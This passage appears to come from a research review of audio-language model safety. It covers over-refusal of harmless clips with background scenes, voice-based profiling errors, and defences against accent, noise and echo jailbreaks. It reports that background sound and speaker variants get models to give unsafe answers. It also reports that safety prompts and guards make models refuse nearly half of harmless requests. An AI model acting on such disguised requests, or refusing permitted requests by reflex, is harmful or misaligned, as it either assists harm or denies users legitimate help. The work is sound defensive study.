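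The same models sometimes respond to voices when they should not. In the fairness tasks, the model must say which of two equally qualified candidates is more suitable. On questions about competence, Gemini-3-Pro stayed neutral 69% of the time when the English text stated a difference such as gender, 53% when a speaker read that text aloud, and only 4% when the difference was in the candidates' own voices. Some of this came from pressure to choose, since adding an explicit neutral option raised the average rate of neutral answers to the voice-only questions, though only from 2.8% to 14.3%.

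The choices were often systematic. Given the same recordings, Gemini-3-Pro favoured calm speakers over emotional ones when the question was in English, and the reverse when it was in Chinese. It has evidently not learned a consistent rule about when a voice is relevant.

### Harmful-sounding words in a harmless scene

Background sound can also be a reason to answer. Someone might ask how to get past the guards without being seen while a video game plays in the background (an invented example). *AOR-Bench* has 500 clips of this type, with ten spoken lines for each of 50 scenes, plus versions in different voices. The scenes cover farming, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports. The researchers generated videos, extracted their soundtracks and had several language models check that each line was harmless in its scene. Three people then judged a sample of 50. They considered 92% of the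 lines harmful on their own and 95% harmless with the background.

The published results give the refusal rate O for the full clips and a score M that combines it with T, the refusal rate for the same speech without the background. M is the harmonic mean of T and 1 − O, so T can be recovered:

T = M(1 − O) / (2(1 − O) − M)

For GPT-Audio, O is 0.428 and M is 0.4817, which makes T about 0.416. The same calculation for all 12 models gives this table:

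| Model | Refused, speech alone | Refused, harmless scene added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 49% |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 57% | 45% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini-3 | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini-2 | 48% | 38% |
| Kimi-Audio | 90% | 30% |
| Step-Audio-2-Mini | 64% | 27% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 26% | 20% |
| MiMo-Audio | 41% | 18% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 18% |

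On average, the models refused 37% of the harmless clips. The background scene barely changed GPT-Audio's refusal rate, but Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio refused far less often when the clip included it. Those two may have understood the scene, or the background may have acted as noise and led to off-topic answers. The judge checked only whether the model refused, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Qwen2-Audio's poor use of vocal cues in other tests makes the noise explanation at least as likely.

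Adding a written description of the scene reduced the average refusal rate in all 12 models, so part of the problem is that models fail to use information in the sound. Asking GPT-Audio to describe the background and the request before answering cut its rate from 43% to 18%. *AOR-Bench* gives no figures for how this instruction affected responses to requests that really were harmful.

That omission matters because background sound is easy to fake. An attacker gains little from a sound that makes a model more careful, but anyone can play a video game behind a harmful request to make it seem harmless. A model can reasonably use the scene to interpret an ambiguous sentence, but it should not give instructions that would be dangerous if the scene turned out to be a recording.

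### Profiling and mistaken guesses

The main objection to using vocal cues is that a model has to guess about the speaker. A model that can hear that someone is a child may also guess their income or health, and it may guess wrong.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, played about 22,000 clips of real speakers to 13 models and asked about eight personal traits. The nine models listed as open-source identified gender correctly 93% of the time on average and refused fewer than 1% of those questions. Other guesses were much less reliable. *VoxSafeBench* reused some of the clips, and all eight model versions it tested scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on a question about health. None refused more than 11% of the health questions. Both false and accurate profiles could therefore harm people.

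Guesses about a speaker's age are also unreliable. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested three models on recordings of children aged about 5 to 11. Depending on the model and the recordings, between 2.5% and 42.5% of answers placed the child over 13. In a test with several kinds of background noise, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in only 6% of answers, but over 27 attempts per child it misjudged 68% of the children at least once. A confident answer can also have no basis in the recording. When a software fault made the audio files unreadable, the model still gave ages, averaging 37 for children whose average age was 7, and described their voices as mature and adult.

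Alcohol makes speech slower and less clearly articulated, according to the review *Voice Stress Analysis*, but so do some illnesses. In *Rare diseases, body, and stigma*, Aureliano, do Valle and Nóbrega (2026) studied Brazilian families with Machado–Joseph disease, an inherited disorder that affects balance and speech, and report that others often think people with the disease are drunk. *Psychosocial Well-Being in Persons with Aphasia Participating in a Nursing Intervention* describes a stroke survivor whose business contact ended a phone call with "I will call you back when you are sober." A speech-language model has no more information than that caller had. Illness can also make emotion hard to judge. Parkinson's disease can flatten the voice, and *Reformulating Psychological Difficulties in People with Parkinson's Disease* cites studies in which even carers often misread how a person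 with the disease felt.

False alarms can also outnumber correct detections when the cue is rare. Suppose that children ask 200 of every 10,000 questions, and that a model recognises 83% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for children. It would flag 166 children and 490 adults, so about three in four of the people it told to fetch an adult would be adults. Only the 83% comes from a real test, but the result would be similar for any rare cue with a modest rate of false alarms.

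One could reply that a model that ignores the voice is also guessing, because it assumes that everyone is an adult. The words alone don't reliably show a speaker's age. From 30-second transcripts, Gemini and GPT-4o each judged more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13. From recordings of the same speech, Gemini made this mistake for 11.6% of the children and GPT-4o for 2.5%.

A stronger reply is that a model can respond to an uncertain cue without refusing. An adult loses little by hearing that children should ask for help with a knife. Gemini-3-Pro warned the user and then answered for most of the English questions with bystanders. If a user's speech is slurred, a model could advise anyone who has been drinking or feels unwell not to drive. This advice suits both a drunk person and a person having a stroke, without accusing either. *VoxSafeBench* would give that answer no credit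 unless it also mentioned the slurring. This scoring rule seems wrong, because it rewards a model for telling a disabled person that they sound drunk.

Another option is to check the model's guess about the speaker's age. Stewart and colleagues treated a speaker as over 13 only if the model said so and also gave a numerical estimate of at least 13. This reduced the error rate to below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. In the worst combination, 24% of the children were still treated as over 13 at least once in three attempts. The study included no adults, so it did not measure how many the rule would wrongly treat as children.

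Using a cue to choose an answer is different from reporting or storing a profile of the speaker. A model could simplify its advice for a child and still refuse to tell a caller's bank how rich the caller sounds. None of the models in *VoxSafeBench* came close to doing both. GPT-4o-Audio refused 45% of the profiling questions, far more than any other model, but never adjusted its answers for a child's voice.

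These replies justify mild responses, such as a warning or a question, when cues are uncertain. They are a much weaker defence of refusing someone outright because of how they sound. Asking about gender is clearly better than guessing it, because the right medical advice can depend on a person's sex and, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a voice does not always match the speaker's gender identity.

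| Factor | Should it change the answer? | Reason or suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | Ignore | It says nothing about the risk of answering |
| Codec, phone line, echo or steady noise | Ignore | If words are lost, the model should ask the speaker to repeat them |
| Pitch, loudness or speaking rate alone | Ignore | People differ naturally, and each has many causes |
| Second voice giving instructions | Ignore as a command | The speaker may not have intended it, and an attacker may have added it |
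| Child's voice | Should matter | For risky activities, suggest adult help |
| Child in the background | Should matter | Hold back or tone down adult material |
| Bystanders | Should matter | Warn the user before discussing something private |
| Slurred speech | Depends | Relevant to driving or medicines, but illness is a possible cause |
| Anger or distress | Depends | Relevant if someone could get hurt, but easy to misread |
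| Gender of the voice | Depends | Irrelevant to refusals and hiring; ask if it matters medically |
| Harmless background scene | Depends | Can clarify ambiguous words, but should not unlock dangerous instructions |

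## Whether one remedy protects against several factors

A remedy for failures caused by an accent or an echo usually makes a model's answers depend less on how the speech sounds. The same remedy could stop the model from noticing a child's voice, which should change some answers. Testers therefore need to measure what a remedy damages as well as which factors it protects against.

Testing a remedy against several factors also gives evidence about why models fail. If training on noisy speech also restored refusals of harmful requests in accented speech, the failures under noise and accent would probably have a common cause. But a remedy that makes a model refuse more requests of every kind will help against every factor, whatever the cause, so this inference holds only if the model still answers harmless requests.

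### Cleaning the sound

A denoiser estimates which parts of the spectrogram are noise and turns them down. It could help with fans, traffic and hiss, and related software reduces echo, but a denoiser can't correct for an accent, an angry voice or a fast pace. It may also remove weak consonants, or the background sounds that reveal a child in the room.

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested the denoiser MetricGAN+ on 500 mock medical consultations in English, recorded by employees of the Indian health technology company EkaCare. They added three kinds of noise at three levels each, and four recognisers transcribed every recording with and without denoising. Denoising increased the errors in all 40 comparisons, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. The table shows word error rates with hospital noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, and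 the errors that denoising added under the loudest white noise:

| Recogniser | Hospital noise | Hospital noise, denoised | Added by denoising, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% | +34.9 |
| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% | +11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3% | 12.3% | +46.6 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% | +14.8 |

Denoising raised the error rate by 1.3 to 3.2 points even on the recordings without added noise, so the denoiser itself damages the speech. A likely reason is that MetricGAN+ was trained to maximise automatic scores of how good speech sounds to people. Modern recognisers can cope with noise because they were trained on noisy recordings, but those recordings probably contained few of the artefacts that a denoiser leaves.

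The study covers only one denoiser, so it does not show that all denoising harms recognition. Parrotlet-a is also EkaCare's own product. The earlier studies that Chondhekar and colleagues cite had mixed results, and one found that denoising can introduce or amplify demographic bias. A remedy for noise might therefore make recognition worse for some accents.

Many users get noise suppression by default on their phones and computers, and its effect on refusals could go either way.

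### Training on varied audio

A developer can add noise or echo to training clips, or change their speed, and keep the target answers the same, so that the model learns to give the same answer however a request sounds. In principle, this could protect against any factor that software can imitate. But the model might also learn to ignore tone of voice. If the developer alters only the harmful requests, the model might learn to refuse anything that sounds odd.

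There is little evidence that training on one factor helps with another. The closest case here is Parrotlet-a, which combines Whisper's encoder with a different language model. EkaCare trained it for English speech in Indian healthcare, and as the noise got louder, Parrotlet-a's error rate rose much less than Whisper's. Training for an accent and a specialised vocabulary may therefore have helped with noise. However, the training recordings may also have been noisy, and knowing medical terms makes it easier to guess a word masked by noise. Neither system answers requests, so the comparison provides no evidence about refusal.

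Training can also make a model more sensitive to the voice. In March 2026, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio on 4,500 questions, each recorded by two speakers who differed in age, gender or emotion. The target answer suited the speaker, so the same words had two different correct answers. They kept the encoder fixed and updated only the first 15 layers of the language model. During training, an extra classifier also predicted the speaker's traits from the vectors at layer 14.

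On the 70 questions about everyday dangers in children's voices, the number of suitable answers rose from 5 to 68 for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 3 to 69 for Kimi-Audio, although the training questions did not include these topics. Across all the age questions, half of them in adult voices, about 97% of answers suited the speaker, so the models also rarely treated adults as children. Scores for general helpfulness fell by about one point out of 100.

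The gains may be smaller for real children, because the training and the test apparently used the same 11 synthetic child voices. For gender, Qwen2.5-Omni gave suitable answers 96.5% of the time with the voices from its gender training and 90% to 92% of the time with other voices. Kimi-Audio's rate fell from 96.5% to between 68.5% and 75% with other voices, so it had partly learned to recognise particular voices. Emotion was harder for both models, which gave suitable answers 75% to 81% of the time.

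Yang and colleagues do not report whether the trained models still refuse harmful requests. This gap matters because Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found in 2026 that fine-tuning the same two models on harmless spoken questions could make them much less likely to refuse such requests. Training that teaches a model to send a child to a parent might also make it more willing to help an adult make a weapon.

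### Changing the model's internal vectors

A remedy that acts inside the language model doesn't need to identify what changed the sound, so it could protect against several factors. The drift correction by Guo and colleagues is one example, although they did not test it on each factor separately.

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, replace some of the model's internal values instead. They compare how strongly each artificial neuron responds to an altered clip and to a clean version of it, select the neurons that changed most, and give them their values from the clean version. In real use there is no clean version, so a denoiser has to produce an approximate one. These are the costs for Qwen2-Audio on ordinary tasks, with word error rates for clear and more difficult recordings of people reading aloud:

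| Remedy | Errors, clear speech | Errors, difficult speech | Answer quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Denoiser alone | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| White noise added, lowest level | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| 10% of neurons replaced in the encoder | 2.86% | 6.27% | 6.41 |
| 5% of neurons replaced in the language model | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |

Replacing values in the language model did not reduce the quality of its answers, but adding a constant to 0.1% of the encoder's neurons raised the word error rate on clear speech from under 3% to 86%. The method also triples the computation for each request.

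Djanibekov and colleagues tested the remedy only on waveforms optimised against the model, so how well it would protect against everyday changes in sound is unknown. Random noise caused no failures in their tests, so the remedy had nothing to fix. They also used the true clean recording to measure protection but a denoised one to measure side effects, so real protection may be weaker than the reported 99%. They used a text search to judge which answers were safe, which could count garbled answers as successes. Accents pose a more basic problem for the method, because no denoiser can supply the "clean" version of an accented voice.

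A permanent change to the model avoids the need for a clean version. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) started from the average difference between the vectors for harmful requests that the model refuses and those for similar harmless requests. It kept the parts of this difference that most increase the chance of an answer beginning with "I", as in "I'm sorry". Training then moved the vectors for harmful requests in that direction and those for harmless requests the opposite way. It penalized large changes to the model and again left the encoder fixed.

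Each of the 700 harmful training questions had a harmless counterpart that differed by a few words. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats was matched with one about teaching it to befriend them. The harmless counterparts discourage the model from refusing a question because of a single alarming word. The next table compares reshaping with the best ordinary method in the study, which trains only the first word of the answer. Qwen-Audio needs a typed prompt alongside the spoken question, while the other two models received only speech.

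| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe, ordinary | Unsafe, reshaped | Harmless refused before | Harmless refused, ordinary | Harmless refused, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.6% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 6.2% | 2.2% |

Reshaping was about as safe as ordinary training and caused far fewer wrongful refusals, raising them by an average of 0.9 points. Its main drawback was in Qwen-Audio, the oldest model, whose helpfulness score fell from 6.0 to 5.4 out of 10. The harmless twins mattered too. When ordinary training used unrelated harmless questions instead, Qwen2-Audio refused 16.6% of harmless requests.

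All of this speech was plain and synthetic. If models are generally weak at refusing spoken requests, reshaping should also help with accents and echo, because it gives every harmful spoken request a larger margin. Reshaping may help little if echo moves requests in a direction that the training never covered. The code and data are public, so the easiest next step would be to test the reshaped models on altered clips.

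### Safety instructions

A written instruction to refuse harmful requests takes almost no effort to add and could in principle help with every factor, but it may also make the model refuse harmless requests.

For their May 2026 comparison, Feng and colleagues wrote an instruction that tells the model to refuse requests for practical help with harm. It also tells the model to answer harmless ones normally, including historical and fictional requests about sensitive topics. They tested it on their ten open models, along with VoiceShield, a guard that checks each spoken request before the model receives it. These are the average rates:

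| | No defence | VoiceShield | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, plain speech | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| Unsafe, any of 20 speaker variants | 0.458 | 0.441 | 0.098 |
| Unsafe, any of 20 signal variants | 0.223 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| Unsafe, role-play rewording | 0.376 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.171 | 0.307 | 0.461 |

The instruction removed 79% of the failures among speaker variants and 90% among signal variants. But the models also refused nearly half of the harmless requests, even though the instruction told them to answer these. The harmless requests all used a plain English voice, so the refusal rate could be higher for people with accents or noisy connections.

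Much of the protection seems to come from models refusing more requests of every kind. In the five models whose refusals of harmless requests rose most, by 34 to 50 points, 2% to 19% of the speaker-variant failures remained. In the other five, refusals of harmless requests rose by only 9 to 19 points. In four of those, 17% to 38% of the failures remained, and in the fifth, MOSS-Audio-4B, the unsafe-response rate rose from 0.12 to 0.22. It had refused 56% of harmless requests before it received the instruction.

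The instruction that Roh and colleagues tested was less effective. It included three examples of harmful questions with ideal refusals, translated into the language of the speech. They tried it on German and Italian requests with the guitar reverberation, using the four models that accept such an instruction:

| Model | German, before | German, after | Italian, before | Italian, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
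| MERaLiON | 44.7% | 30.5% | 31.3% | 18.8% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 22.9% | 25.4% | 47.1% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.8% | 52.3% | 50.2% | 44.3% |
| Ultravox | 47.8% | 30.4% | 39.3% | 19.4% |

The average unsafe-response rate fell from 43% to 34%, so about four fifths of the failures remained. The paper's text reports a fall of 19.9 points in Italian for Qwen2-Audio, but the table lists this result under Ultravox.

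This instruction may have helped less than the one from 2026 because the distortion was severe. Whisper got about a third of the words wrong on these reverberant clips, and an instruction to refuse harmful requests can't help a model that has not understood the request. Llama Guard 3 may also have flagged some off-topic answers, which a safety instruction would not necessarily prevent. The two tests also used different models and languages.

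Cheng and colleagues placed a synthesised spoken instruction to refuse illegal, harmful or unethical content before every clip in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*. Unsafe-response rates fell in every model they evaluated, but they call the remaining rates concerningly high. A spoken instruction passes through the same frontend as the request, and a user could contradict it in the next sentence. The experiment also has no control with an unrelated opening sentence, so it cannot show whether the longer audio alone changes the answers. Neither they nor Roh and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests, so either instruction could increase such refusals as much as in the 2026 comparison.

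### What an effective instruction implies about the frontend

A written instruction does not pass through the audio frontend, so it can't restore information the frontend has lost. If the instruction makes a model refuse a harmful request again, either the language model received enough information to recognise the harm or it is refusing everything. On plain speech, the model still answered just over half of the harmless requests, so it was not refusing everything. Nobody tested harmless requests with the altered speech, so the model may have been refusing everything there.

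In the simplified refusal formula, the model refuses any request that scores above zero, and an instruction acts roughly like an increase in the constant b. If the instruction adds 1 to every score, the echoing request from the earlier example goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model refuses it again. But a harmless request with a score of −0.8 rises to 0.2, so the model refuses it too. The real results follow the same pattern, with fewer unsafe answers and more wrongful refusals.

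This is evidence against the version of the frontend explanation in which altered sound makes the model unsafe mainly because the harmful words never reach the language model. It is compatible with a frontend that shifts the vectors but preserves their meaning, and with a refusal mechanism that is weak for speech in general. Lost words remain a plausible cause for the reverberant clips, where most failures persisted despite the instruction.

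### Guard models

VoiceShield, the guard in the 2026 comparison, is a Whisper-based classifier. When it classifies a spoken request as harmful, it returns a fixed refusal and the main model never runs. The check takes about 0.14 seconds. VoiceShield cut the unsafe-response rate from 0.176 to 0.004 when Feng and colleagues reworded requests as explicit commands to ignore safety rules, but it had almost no effect against speaker variants.

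This failure may have little to do with accent or emotion, because most of the speaker variants were not in English, and a guard with poor coverage of other languages would miss them. The any-of-20 rule is also especially strict for a guard, which has to block every version that would otherwise succeed. If three versions of a request would get unsafe answers and the guard independently blocked each one 60% of the time, it would block all three only 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time.

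The average fall of 1.7 points is weak evidence that VoiceShield gives any protection. In three of the models, the measured rate of unsafe answers for speaker variants rose by one or two requests in 100. A guard that only blocks requests cannot cause new unsafe answers, so those rises must come from variation between runs or from the judge. VoiceShield's drawback is much clearer, since it nearly doubled the share of harmless requests refused.

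A guard that checks the audio of the request may fail on the same sounds as the main model, particularly if both use Whisper. A guard that checks the model's written answer never receives the altered sound, so it could catch a clearly harmful answer whatever the accent, noise or codec. The 2026 comparison did not include a guard for answers, although OpenAI used one for GPT-4o. Such a guard could still misjudge rambling answers to garbled requests, and it would not detect that a child had received the instructions for using a knife.

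### Training on one factor and testing on the others

None of these studies shows whether a remedy for one factor also protects against another. A direct test would start with several copies of an open model that fails noticeably under accent, anger, noise and echo. The tester would train one copy for each factor, using speech with that factor, and a control copy on clean speech. All the copies would get the same harmful and harmless requests, the same target answers and the same amount of training. The control is essential because the reshaping results show that training on clean speech alone can greatly reduce unsafe answers.

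The tester would then play new requests to every copy, using new speakers, noises and rooms, so that a copy could not succeed by recognising its training clips. The tester should also match the factors for word error rate. The transfer from training factor i to test factor j is then

T(i, j) = (Cⱼ − Uᵢⱼ) / (Cⱼ − C₀)

where Cⱼ is the control's unsafe-response rate under factor j, C₀ is its rate on clean speech, and Uᵢⱼ is the rate under factor j for the copy trained on factor i. A value of 1 means that the training removed all the extra failures that factor j causes, and 0 means that it removed none. For example, if the control gives unsafe answers to 12% of echoing requests and 2% of clean ones, and the copy trained on accents gives them to 5% of echoing requests, the transfer from accent to echo is (12 − 5) / (12 − 2) = 0.7.

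The numbers in the next table are invented. In each cell, the first number is what we might see if all four factors shared one mechanism, and the second is what we might see if speaker and channel factors had separate mechanisms.

| Trained on | Tested on accent | Tested on anger | Tested on noise | Tested on echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accent** | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.0 |
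| **Anger** | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.1 |
| **Noise** | 0.7 / 0.0 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.6 |
| **Echo** | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 |

The informative cells are the eight that pair a speaker factor with a channel factor. They average 0.71 with a shared mechanism and 0.06 with separate ones. Real results might fit neither pattern. If echo acts through a separate weakness, as the comparison between echo and filtering suggested, only training on echo would help with echo.

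High transfer across all factors could come from either a shared weakness in the frontend or a weak refusal mechanism. Repeating the experiment with only the projector trainable, and then with only the language model trainable, would help to distinguish them, although a language model can learn to compensate for a faulty frontend. If the refusal mechanism is the problem, the control copy's training on clean speech should already remove most failures under every factor, leaving little for the other copies to improve.

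The tester also needs a matching table for harmless requests, because without it a copy that refused everything would look better than a perfect cure. In the echo example, that copy would have a transfer of 12 / 10, or 1.2.

About 500 test requests would be enough to tell the two invented patterns apart. Suppose the accent-trained copy responds safely to 40 echoing requests that the control answers unsafely, and unsafely to 5 that the control answers safely. The difference of 7 points then has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, which puts the transfer between roughly 0.4 and 1.0, a range that excludes 0.1 but includes 0.5. Each training run should also be repeated with different random selections of requests, since fine-tuning results can vary considerably with the data. In the two studies by Yang and colleagues, one run on two graphics processors took about 35 minutes for reshaping and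 70 minutes for the training on vocal cues. At those speeds, training all five copies three times would take only 9 to 18 hours.
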